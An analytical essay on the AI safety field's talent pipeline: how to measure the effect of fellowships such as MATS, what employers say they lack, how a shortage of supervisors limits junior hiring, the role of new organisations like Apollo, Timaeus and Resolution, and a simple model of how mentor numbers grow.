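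The method doesn't require a survey, because researchers can often find people's jobs and publications online. It also works well when selectors are bad at fine distinctions, because chance then largely decides who lands just above the line. Economists have used similar designs to study early-career research grants and start-up programmes. Rejected applicants did not apply to be studied, so the audit advised programmes to get their consent or document a legal basis for using the data, and not to report results for individuals.

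The main weakness is that cohorts are small. Suppose a programme compares 60 people just above the line with 60 just below it, and half of the rejected group work in AI safety. The programme would have to raise that share by about 25 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A smaller effect could easily justify the programme's cost and still go unnoticed, so finding no effect in a small study would be poor evidence that the programme had none. With 600 people on each side, which would require pooling many programmes, the comparison could detect an effect of about 8 points. A full discontinuity analysis needs even more people, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score on each side of the line.

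MATS's admissions also don't fit the textbook case, in which a single score decides who gets in, because mentors choose the fellows. In summer 2026, scores did largely decide which applicants reached the mentors, and many applicants were close to that cutoff. But only 126 of the 804 who reached the mentors received offers, and those who barely passed the cutoff were probably less likely than average to get one. Even if the fellowship changed every fellow's career, the careers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff would differ only slightly on average.

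The 63 people whom mentors ranked that summer but MATS turned down would make a better comparison group, although mentors may have preferred the people who got offers. For those who join another fellowship, the comparison would measure MATS against the next-best programme. Others will apply again, and MATS says it often accepts people after several attempts. A researcher should keep reapplicants in the rejected group and report how many later became fellows, because dropping them would remove some of the group's most successful members.

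The tests would measure the effect on borderline applicants, while programmes may exist for their best participants. Someone who had selected participants for ML4Good wrote that it ran its camps mostly for about three people in each group of 15, and expected those three to achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants were also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both could be right, since a fellowship might speed up an outstanding researcher's work without being necessary for it. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 still needs to know the effect on borderline applicants.

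Kidd gave several reasons why MATS would not admit applicants by lottery as an experiment. He compared the field's situation to wartime and expected very powerful AI within a few years, so admitting slightly worse fellows now could do lasting damage. Mentors volunteer their time, and the best would refuse to supervise people they had not chosen. Important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme.

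These are good objections to the lottery a commenter had proposed, but not to the audit's own design. Looking up past applicants would not change who gets in or require anything of mentors, and most earlier cohorts finished more than 18 months ago. But before summer 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants, so someone would have to collect the old rankings and check that they are roughly comparable.

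Kidd also said that MATS's main aim was to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. A comparison group could also test whether MATS mainly saves time. If it does, fellows should be well ahead of the near misses after a year, and the near misses should have caught up by the third or fourth year.

Because a retrospective analysis is easy to do, a programme could run one privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Commenters on the audit suggested publishing the method and the definition of success before anyone sees the data. The person who judges each career should also not know who was a fellow, since "works in AI safety" can be interpreted generously.

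### Employment and useful research

Even a perfect comparison of careers would not show whether the research is worth doing. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argued that most of the field studies problems because they are tractable. He compared its researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. On this view, a fellowship could place all its graduates in safety jobs and still add almost no useful research.

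Wentworth explained this with two imaginary newcomers. One studies how to get an AI system to report what it really knows, even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why this is hard, but she has no results and gives up. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He produces some modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks this work does nothing for the problems that matter most. Repeated across many careers, this fills the field with people who can show progress on easier questions.

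Wentworth added that newcomers often turn away from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to begin, and justify this afterwards. He blamed recruitment through effective altruism's student groups, which he thought brought in fairly ordinary science students. In his view, progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, and no short training programme can replace years of study. If he is right, the field should recruit experienced people from mathematics-heavy sciences, and more training places for typical newcomers would do little good.

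Kidd replied that this was a poor description of MATS. Only about 20% of the fellows in its previous four programmes were undergraduates, and about half of the people it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants. That weakens Wentworth's account of how people enter, but not his claim about what they know, since only 12 of the 90 fellows in summer 2024 had finished a doctorate. Kidd also rejected the example, arguing that nobody had shown the first newcomer's problem was impossible and that she may have given up at the first obstacle.

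Other readers doubted that anyone can identify the core problems so confidently. One pointed out that leading theorists list different ones, so most of them must be wrong about something. A researcher who refuses to be distracted may therefore spend years on an irrelevant question, and this reader guessed that such stubbornness had wasted as much effort as the search for easy problems. Wentworth's main evidence in favour of physicists was his impression that they quickly see ways to start, especially those at a theory conference called ILIAD, but people who see a way to start don't necessarily make progress. One of the conference's organisers called his dismissal of other research unfair.

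Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few good researchers can still make progress. He compared alignment to language models, whose early successes many experts dismissed as superficial. Wentworth answered that in alignment the most admired work was poor too, but conceded that research on the inner workings of models might be on course to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought much of what Wentworth criticised was a sensible choice of solvable problems.

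His point about incentives has the best support, because even people who disagree with his conclusions recognise it. One commenter wrote that they would have stopped rushing out papers sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Kidd agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to compete for grants so early, and wanted some to have one or two years of unconditional funding. That would let them attempt harder problems, but funders would have little evidence for deciding whose grants to renew.

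In the discussion of the audit, Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could rate fellows' research as an early measure of its value. Wentworth and a typical MATS mentor would choose different experts, and their panels would probably favour different papers. Both panels could rate the same anonymised papers a few years after a cohort finishes. Papers that both rated highly would be the safest evidence that a fellowship had led to useful research, although the fellows might have written them without the fellowship.

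## What employers said they lacked, 2024 to 2026

A fellow's research usually stops when the stipend ends, unless an employer or a funder starts paying for it. MATS and 80,000 Hours have asked employers three times since 2024 what kinds of people they need or can't find. The answers differ, partly because different employers answered different questions.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

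In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the field, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published that May, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory with experiments and open up new research directions. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but are most useful as managers or communicators. Many experienced researchers fit more than one type.

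| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. MATS left policy organisations out of the analysis because it had too little information about them.

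The company teams wanted people to run their long backlog of experiments. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea, so they wanted people to pursue that idea and had little use for a second Connector. When these organisations reached about 20 staff, their founders could no longer manage everyone themselves and began to look for Amplifiers. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on established research directions.

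One reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking companies how many chief executives they want. Some of the most useful Connectors would start their own organisations, so low demand from employers doesn't show that the field has enough of them.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the first row of the table. The team had recently announced that managers were its most important hire and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. It was struggling to find people who had worked in a research or engineering setting, liked managing and cared about the team's research. yams, replying for MATS, saw no conflict, because one manager makes room for 5 to 10 Iterators. yams added that many interviewees wanted roughly 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

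An employer with that wish list wants five times as many Iterators as Amplifiers, but it can't use the 50 Iterators without the 10 managers. If the table's rankings reflect how many people employers would like to have, Iterators can rank first even when a shortage of Amplifiers is what limits hiring. yams estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees to an organisation that could not have hired the team without one.

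MATS began the interviews to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. Its staff found that the claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, people skills often mattered more than original research ideas. Some of those organisations had noticed that candidates with a strong vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they preferred good managers with some knowledge of AI safety.

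Too few managers were entering the field, although they should be the easiest of the three types to find outside it. yams and colleagues thought that organisations often succeeded in hiring managers with little background in AI safety, whereas an outside Iterator might need six months of training or more. One hiring manager has since offered a possible reason for the shortage. He said he could teach a safety researcher to manage people adequately, but could not give a business graduate enough technical understanding to set research priorities. Employers who think this way will pass over many experienced managers who apply from other industries, and will hire managers from the same small group that supplies their senior researchers.

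### The 2025 survey of 38 leaders

80,000 Hours and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Their *Survey results* (2025) lists four kinds of people that employers found hardest to hire: potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. A chief of staff helps the head of an organisation run it, a role close to what MATS calls an Amplifier.

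Senior researchers are missing from the list, possibly because the survey covered more than technical organisations, and policy groups answered for themselves this time. 80,000 Hours published the results as advice to job-seekers and did not say how many leaders named each profile. A profile can also be hard to find even when few employers want it. If only two employers each want a Mandarin speaker and neither can find one, Mandarin speakers are scarce, but a third recruit would have no vacancy to fill.

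Several respondents thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI safety for most jobs, though not for technical research. If they are right, policy work has a different bottleneck from technical work. A European civil servant could be ready for a job within months of becoming interested, so the difficulty is getting her interested. Some European posts also require citizenship, which an American cannot get through a fellowship. Publicity and recruitment in particular countries could therefore do more for policy research than another general course would.

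MATS's interviews later that year support part of this. Employers in policy said many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how a legislature differs from an executive department. They thought people learned this by working in government rather than by reading. MATS interviewed fewer people in policy than in technical work, though, and neither study shows how many policy posts were unfilled.

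### How a shortage of supervisors shuts out juniors

Of the three studies, the 23 interviews of late 2025 gave the clearest answer for technical organisations. MATS concluded from them that these organisations lacked senior people able to supervise. This shortage could keep employers that have money from hiring people who could be trained.

Suppose a senior researcher has 10 hours a week for supervision. An independent colleague needs one of those hours and a promising junior needs four. The employer can pay for five people and would like all five to be independent, which would take five hours. If only one independent researcher applies, the employer can add two juniors, bringing the total to nine hours. The remaining hour is too little for a third junior, so two posts stay empty, and more money for salaries would not fill them.

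The employer also can't be sure which applicants are independent. If half of those who seem independent turn out to need four hours, each such hire takes 2.5 hours on average, and the senior researcher can support four of them. Suppose instead that a trusted colleague has worked with the applicants and recommends only those who did well alone, so that 90% of them are independent. The average falls to 1.3 hours, and the same researcher can support seven. A reliable reference therefore saves the senior researcher's time, which is what the employer is shortest of. Employers told MATS that references from professors were little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. They trusted references from safety researchers whose standards they already knew.

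Some of the people this excludes would have become independent with a year or two of help. Training them might benefit the field but not the employer. Suppose a junior needs four hours of supervision a week in the first year and one in the second, and from the third year can spend four hours a week supervising someone else. The employer doesn't recover the time until the fourth year, and only if the junior stays that long. If the junior leaves after two years, another organisation gets the benefit. An employer who expects very powerful AI within three years has even less reason to train anyone. So employers may reject more juniors than is good for the field, even if each employer is choosing sensibly.

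Fellowships take some of this burden off employers, who can watch a fellow work before committing to hire them. But employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who performs well under close supervision, and they wanted longer trials. Some also suggested four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. A trial that short could show whether someone works well with a particular team, but it probably wouldn't show whether they can work independently if even three months is often too short for that.

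MATS also proposed that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort and could help fellows whose mentors don't personally know the employer. But mentors want their fellows to find jobs, so their ratings could become as generous as professors' recommendation letters. Employers could guard against this by comparing each mentor's past ratings with how the fellows later performed.

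Headcount rules, rather than a lack of supervision, prevented hiring at some large organisations. Adding a job there requires an executive's approval, so better-trained juniors or more supervisors would not create one.

Fellows face a different obstacle at the companies that build the most capable models. These companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. In product work, a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill most of these product jobs with their own engineers, because nobody can practise the work elsewhere. They can therefore increase their safety staff considerably without hiring any fellows.

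### How far to trust the supervision account

MATS benefits if people believe parts of this account, because fellowships look more valuable when employers rely on long trials and references from known researchers. MATS also ended its report by asking for donations. It reported no counts, so we can't tell whether eight or 20 of the 23 interviewees complained about supervision.

If employers can't supervise more juniors, training more of them will mostly increase competition for jobs. Yet in 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. That makes sense only if enough fellows can work almost independently when they finish, or if they go on to create jobs. That autumn, MATS added a track for founders and people who want to run programmes, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

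Some support also comes from people who have no fellowship to promote. Anthropic's interpretability team said it was short of managers more than a year before the second round of MATS interviews. 80,000 Hours' respondents had trouble finding chiefs of staff, who can take administrative work off researchers' hands. The jobs differ slightly, and a good chief of staff may be unable to supervise an experiment, but in both cases organisations struggled to find people who make others productive.

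The evidence is weaker on how long the shortage will last. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent pattern. By late 2025, employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the three types were still useful and that the emphasis had shifted. A student who trains for what employers lack today could easily finish after employers' needs have changed.

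### The fellowship graduates of 2026

In April 2026, Weronika Zurek, who works on bringing people into AI safety and had joined the field that January through the Astra Fellowship, reviewed about three years of published material on its hiring. Her review also describes a shortage of senior technical researchers, but it adds little independent support because, as she acknowledges, it relies heavily on MATS. Its main contribution concerns the supply of candidates. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, more than all known safety organisations together employed in 2025.

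The review gives this total without listing the programmes behind it. Zurek's figures for acceptance rates and unfilled places came from her own research, which she had not yet published. She later shared a dataset with a reader who asked, and said she was working on further numbers.

Zurek's total can be roughly checked against the sizes of known programmes. Three MATS cohorts the size of the summer 2026 one would produce 360 graduates. SPAR's 137 projects in spring 2026, with just under four participants each, would add about 530, and SPAR expected more than 500 people in the autumn. SPAR's graduates alone would therefore make up between two-fifths and half of Zurek's total.

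If she left SPAR out, her estimate is harder to account for. A count in 2025 found just over 20 full-time fellowships. To reach her estimate, those other than MATS would each need to train some 80 to 110 people a year, and many are much smaller. Pivotal, one of the better known, had 38 places in 2025. Unless the number of programmes has grown very quickly, the estimate probably includes many people who worked on a project for five or ten hours a week. They are a source of future researchers, but most are further from being employable than someone who has spent three months at MATS.

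In the dataset of nine fellowships, about 12% of alumni had already done another fellowship. At that rate, Zurek's total represents roughly 1,750 to 2,200 newcomers. If 80% of them stayed in AI safety, as the dataset's compiler estimated for earlier fellows, the field would need places for 1,400 to 1,750 more people in one year. The known organisations grew by about 700 full-time equivalents in the three years to 2025.

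These figures can't all describe the same process. Headcounts miss universities and some company staff, a few new recruits replace people who leave, and many fellows go back to a degree and don't need a job yet. But the most likely explanation is that the 80% figure will not hold for the graduates of 2026. It comes from smaller and mostly more selective programmes, whose alumni looked for jobs when fewer graduates were looking.

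### Low acceptance rates and empty places

Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A new three-month fellowship in Cape Town accepted about 1% and had 10 fellows, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

Such rates make the field look more closed than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. Someone who makes ten applications, each with a 3% chance of success, has about a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. In practice the decisions are linked because programmes look for similar qualities, so a strong applicant may get four offers while a slightly weaker one gets none. Counting the people who are rejected by every fellowship they apply to would require matching applicants across programmes.

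According to Zurek, many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes far more people applying than programmes can accept. Both can be true if few applicants meet the standard. Zurek suggested that some policy fellowships might have empty places because applicants lacked basic requirements.

But selectors may also overlook good people. Zurek noted that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict performance only moderately well, and some programmes have to read thousands of applications. In summer 2026, 63 people whom MATS mentors had ranked got no offer, and some of them could presumably have filled empty places in other programmes.

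Zurek proposed letting applicants who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship go straight to the interview stage of another. This would save work and help explain the empty places. If the second programme accepted many of these applicants, poor matching had left its places empty. If it rejected nearly all of them after careful assessment, either the programmes select for different things or there is a shortage of suitable applicants.

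Her review found that other jobs also had many applicants but too few suitable people. Openings for generalists often drew hundreds of applications, but employers considered almost none of the applicants suitable. A vacancy for head of operations could stop an organisation from hiring several researchers. Funders struggled to find grant-makers, of whom there were only about 30 to 60 worldwide, and some promising projects went unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. The review found no solid data on whether the field lacks leaders or founders, although many people in it believe it does.

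### Vacancies and the pace of hiring

An employer that says it lacks senior researchers may not have tried to hire one. A post that stayed open for months, even though the employer could afford to fill it and wanted to, would be better evidence of a shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on interviews with mid-career applicants and people involved in hiring, reports such vacancies but doesn't say how many there were or how many were research posts.

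The interviews suggest one way employers create shortages themselves. Five people described jobs that combined several distinct functions because an organisation had put all its unmet needs into one advertisement. Suppose a post requires three unrelated skills, each of which one applicant in eight has, so that only one in 512 has all three. Even with 670 applicants, as one organisation received, there is about a 27% chance that nobody qualifies. If the employer drops one requirement, it can expect about 10 qualified applicants. In such a case, rewriting the advertisement would help more than training or publicity.

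Applicants also thought that employers worried too much about hiring the wrong person. One commenter with experience of financial and professional services said that those industries treat a bad hire as a normal cost of business and an empty post as the bigger risk. A technology worker described companies that make an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. If senior researchers have little time to supervise, small research groups have a reason to be more careful, because a bad hire may take up far more of that time than an empty post would. This reason is weaker for finance or events roles, where a mistake rarely takes up much of a researcher's time.

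The number of advertised jobs is easy to misread too. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours had more than 300 AI safety posts on its job board, which sounds like a lot for a field of about 1,100 people. The number of people hired each year depends on how long the posts stay open:

hires per year = open posts × 12 ÷ average months open.

A long list of vacancies can be a sign of slow hiring. If 300 posts are open at any one time, employers make 1,800 hires a year when they fill each post in two months but only 450 when they take eight, and some give up without hiring anyone. The list also includes operations and policy jobs, and leaves out jobs that employers fill through their contacts. To estimate how many researchers the field can absorb, 80,000 Hours could record when each post opened, when it closed and whether anyone was hired.

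A funder could test the supervision account more directly by randomly assigning small organisations to receive either the salary of a research manager or the same sum for junior researchers. If supervision is the limit, the organisations with money for juniors should struggle to spend it well, while those that gain a manager should hire more juniors within a year or two, using existing budgets or other grants. Managers might be hard to find, as Anthropic's interpretability team discovered, and the time needed to hire them would also be useful evidence. But if the organisations given money for juniors quickly hired people who went on to do good work, they had been short of money, even if they had told interviewers otherwise.

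## New organisations as a source of jobs and mentors

New organisations could employ some of the people who could become good researchers but are turned away because existing employers have no time to supervise another junior. More than a third of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount were at organisations founded after ChatGPT's release. But a new organisation needs money, managers and experienced researchers. If these all come from older organisations, the field has no more researchers than before.

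### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn took part in the winter 2022–23 fellowship under Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research in London, which tests whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* lists a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and a general support grant of $2,178,700 followed. Apollo initially planned to make two to four offers for its testing team, depending on funding and the applicants, according to its post *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*.

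Apollo Research's staff now work on governance, operations and product development as well as research, according to its *About Apollo*. By 2026 Apollo had become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its legal form, and was developing a tool that monitors AI coding agents. It also announced a three-person office in San Francisco and plans for another in Washington in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

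In an early hiring round, Apollo estimated that far more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could hire, and that the applicants could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations. This is fairly direct evidence that technical work had too few positions in 2023. But Apollo was judging people as employees, and new organisations would also have needed leaders. By 2026, in contrast, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* gives "having more hands on deck" as the main thing its monitoring work lacked, though job adverts can be expected to emphasise a need for staff.

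Hobbhahn said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and MATS uses the quote to recruit applicants. His reason is that founders need to know and trust each other, and suitable people are hard to find. This is plausible, but it concerns Apollo's founding rather than his own career. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists a $30,103 grant for independent safety research, awarded in July 2022, before his MATS fellowship. He would probably have worked on AI safety without MATS, perhaps at an existing organisation. AI Safety Camp can also claim some credit for Apollo, since two of its alumni were among the founders.

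Hobbhahn now mentors MATS fellows himself, so in his case the fellowship did eventually produce a mentor as well as an employer.

### Timaeus and its merger into Resolution

Jesse Hoogland was in the same cohort as Hobbhahn, also under Hubinger, and became interested in how AI systems change during training. In August 2023 he and his colleagues received $143,000 for a six-month project on the subject. The money came through Manifund, a platform where selected people called regrantors decide how to spend donors' money. This was Hoogland's first funding, and two of the main people behind it were Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, a director of his fellowship.

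*Announcing Timaeus* (Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the resulting organisation that October and gave its main focus as "research and research-training". Timaeus soon had research assistants, and its early papers also involved independent researchers and a group at the University of Melbourne. Some of its later jobs were contracts of six months to a year because the grants funding them lasted no longer.

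Hoogland calls MATS his "number one recommendation" for people considering the field, but he doesn't say in that testimonial what would have happened without it. He does make that comparison for Manifund, which quotes him in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) as saying that its early support let Timaeus start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". Both founders are describing successes, and a programme doesn't collect testimonials from people whose organisations failed or never got started.

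Timaeus received two grants totalling $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging, together with researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute, into Resolution, a new non-profit for mathematical and experimental work on alignment. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, which the funder's chief executive called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

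Manifund treats this as a spectacular return on its regrantors' $143,000. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. The calculation measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, which is a cost to donors. It would measure success only if the largest grants reliably went to the best research. Manifund also picked the example after seeing that it had turned out well.

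Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but it would add fewer safety researchers than that to the field, because its first staff already worked in it. Its founders say in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one thing that stops funders from spending more, and admit that they may worsen it by recruiting the same people. They do not currently plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. Timaeus had trained newcomers, so the merger could leave fewer openings for juniors even as the number of posts grows.

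Resolution could still enlarge the field by attracting senior people from outside it. Daniel Murfet, a founder of Resolution who led research at Timaeus, gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics for this work. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit norms, which may help it persuade others. Coefficient Giving seems to have had some doubts about whether Resolution could recruit them. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing.

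### Kidd's case for founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives too little status to people who found organisations. Researchers get more prestige, better pay and easier access to advisers, so talented potential founders become researchers instead. He also thinks the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, while founders need to tolerate risk. He wants funders to ask explicitly for new organisations, careers advisers to recommend founding them, and podcasts to interview more founders.

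His main argument starts from the goal of making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33 to 78% a year. By his figures, the number of working researchers grows by 25% a year, enough to make the field six times larger in that time. Hiring one more researcher adds one person, whereas a founder can create jobs for many. A commenter added that an employee's contribution should be compared with that of the next-best candidate, while a founder's organisation might not otherwise exist. That is often true, but the organisation's staff and donors would usually have done something else useful.

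Kidd, who runs MATS and helped found other organisations, acknowledged a conflict of interest and described many of his claims as "hot takes" with less support than he would like. His critics mostly agreed that more people should start organisations, but disagreed about whether praising founders would produce good ones.

The longest objection came from the commenter who claimed that half of a recent MATS cohort couldn't explain the danger from AI. The commenter argued that money and prestige attract people who want them. Selectors can reject these people, but many will stay and learn to look like those who get accepted, which makes references, papers and essays less reliable signs of quality. Rejected people may also press the field to lower its standards, as the commenter thinks has happened at elite universities.

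Kidd replied that he hadn't felt much pressure of this kind and that MATS had raised its standards with every cohort. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic pointed out that the acceptance rate would also fall if the field were attracting more people who don't belong in it. Kidd also cited mentors' ratings, which he said had risen. The critic suspected that newer mentors gave high ratings because they cared mainly about machine-learning skill and were getting it. MATS's own analysis of four cohorts found average ratings almost flat, which gives little support to either side.

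Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts recalled that the fourth had more very impressive people and also more very incompetent ones. This is one person's memory, but standardised selection could well produce that difference by removing weak applicants along with some unusual ones. If good founders are often unusual, a programme could raise the average quality of its participants and still produce fewer good founders.

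Another objection is that safety non-profits have no customers, so one with a bad research plan can survive as long as its funders like it. Selling a product, as Apollo now does, provides some feedback, but customers pay for what helps them today, which may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Founders therefore need good judgement about which problems matter, and the critic wanted them to demonstrate it by writing publicly. Another commenter couldn't think of a successful organisation in the field without at least one very experienced co-founder, and recommended founding only to people who had already worked in the field. If that is right, the field can't create many organisations by encouraging junior people to found them, because founding requires the same experienced people as supervision does.

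The critic feared that most young founders would end up selling AI companies tasks for training their models. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of the AI safety field, and about 150 organisations that he thought promoted AI safety. The critic answered that this business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear.

A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an example of growth going wrong. The participant the recruiter most clearly influenced at its workshops from 2018 to 2020 seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, then left an unrelated job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. But someone who influences many careers through short conversations can't see where most of those careers lead,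 and a founder who hires quickly has a similar problem.

The objections are a good reason to be selective about whom to encourage. They are a weaker reason not to help experienced researchers who already have a plan, since those researchers have shown the judgement the critics ask for.

### Who pays for a new organisation and who runs it

A researcher who wants funding can publish a good paper and get a reference from a well-known scientist. Founders have no such obvious route, Kidd told the podcast host Jacob Haimes. Non-profit funders often start with three to six months of money for a first version of a project, and they rely on references to decide who gets it. MATS alumni have an advantage because leading researchers have supervised them. Relying on references works well for founders like Hoogland, whose mentor could assess his work, but badly for capable managers from other industries.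 Research fellowships are the usual way to earn trust, and they rarely admit people without research skills.

Money has become less scarce, at least for well-known founders. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Others may wait much longer, because so few people assess grants. Julian Hazell, a former grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, says that 30 to 60 grant-makers worldwide give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people gave away $300 million, each would be responsible for nearly $7 million. Resolution's $160 million could instead have paid for about 1,100 projects the size of Timaeus's first, but grant-makers don't have time to assess that many. The shortage of grant-makers therefore favours large organisations with well-known founders, even if small new ones would use the money better.

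Funders are trying to hire. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grant-makers to ten. Funders and careers advisers disagree about how much experience grant-making requires. 80,000 Hours recommends becoming an expert in a field first, whereas Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school. Other employers want experienced people most, so hiring juniors as grant-makers may be sensible if someone can check their decisions.

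Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, so a founder it rejects has few other options. Kidd said that other funders find it very hard to identify good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed, but he said in the same interview that many projects that deserve money don't get it. Both claims could be true if funders mostly hear about founders whom their advisers already know.

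Small donors may also hold back because a larger funder is likely to pay, which delays the project by months. A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that a large funder who later supports a project should repay the small donor who took the risk of funding it first. The small donor could then support another project, and would have a reason to back people it expects larger funders to like. This would speed up funding, but it wouldn't help founders whose ideas are unpopular with large funders.

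Every new organisation must also handle accounts, contracts, payroll and visas. Some of this work is easy to share. Apollo and Timaeus both started under fiscal sponsors, established bodies that receive grants and handle legal duties on a project's behalf. Finance and legal staff can come from any industry, but people who run a research programme or manage its staff usually need to understand the field, and few courses or fellowships train them. Ten organisations with five researchers each may need ten such people, while one organisation with 50 researchers could manage with two or three.

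Resolution's structure is meant to keep the advantages of both. A few research directors will choose their own topics and staff, while sharing security, fundraising and engineering. A researcher with a good idea could then lead a team without becoming a chief executive. The drawback is that all the teams initially depend on one funder.

### Missing figures on births and deaths

Nobody has good data on how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive. One guess from 2026 is that a few dozen at most start each year, fewer survive and perhaps only a handful achieve much. The field has several incubators, which give founders advice, contacts and sometimes money. None appears to have published how many promising founders it turns away, so we can't tell whether the field is short of promising founders or of incubator places.

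MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded an organisation, which would be about 27 people. The number of organisations must be smaller if some of these alumni founded one together, and MATS doesn't report what share of the organisations survived. Kidd told Haimes that many training and community projects got money in the summer of 2022, and that MATS was one of the few still going.

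Even good records would need careful reading, because a simple list would count Timaeus as a closure although its team went on to much better-funded work. An incubator could publish how many organisations in each cohort still employed researchers two years later, and how many of those researchers had come from existing safety jobs. The second number would show how much of the growth was new.

### How slowly mentors multiply

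Kidd still calls mentoring the field's main bottleneck. Yet he told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor for one summer programme, and that over the past few years he had referred at least 100 good mentors to other programmes because MATS had no room for them. New fellowships could use these spare mentors quickly. Training new mentors takes longer, and a simple model shows how much it depends on what happens to fellows after their fellowships.

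Suppose each mentor trains m fellows a year. A share q of the fellows become mentors themselves after L years, and a share d of existing mentors leave each year. The mentors who start this year were fellows L years ago, when there were fewer mentors to train them. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL), so

g + d = mq·e^(−gL).

The left side is the rate at which new mentors must arrive to replace those who leave and allow for growth. The right side is the rate at which former fellows supply them. All the inputs in the table are invented.

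| Change | Fellows per mentor (m) | Share who become mentors (q) | Years needed (L) | Mentors leaving each year (d) | Growth in mentors per year (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 10% | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| One year less to become a mentor | 1.2 | 10% | 2 | 5% | 6% |
| Half as many mentors leave | 1.2 | 10% | 3 | 2.5% | 7% |
| Twice as many fellows | 2.4 | 10% | 3 | 5% | 12% |
| Twice the share become mentors | 1.2 | 20% | 3 | 5% | 12% |
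| Three times the share become mentors | 1.2 | 30% | 3 | 5% | 17% |

The number of mentors doubles in about 13 years if it grows 5% a year, and in about four if it grows 17% a year. If fewer than about 4% of fellows became mentors, the number of mentors would fall, however quickly the fellows learned.

Doubling the number of fellows has the same effect as doubling the share who become mentors, but it would usually cost much more and send twice as many people to look for jobs. If the number of jobs stayed the same, the share who remained long enough to become mentors would probably fall, erasing much of the gain. Neither change would add any mentors in the first three years.

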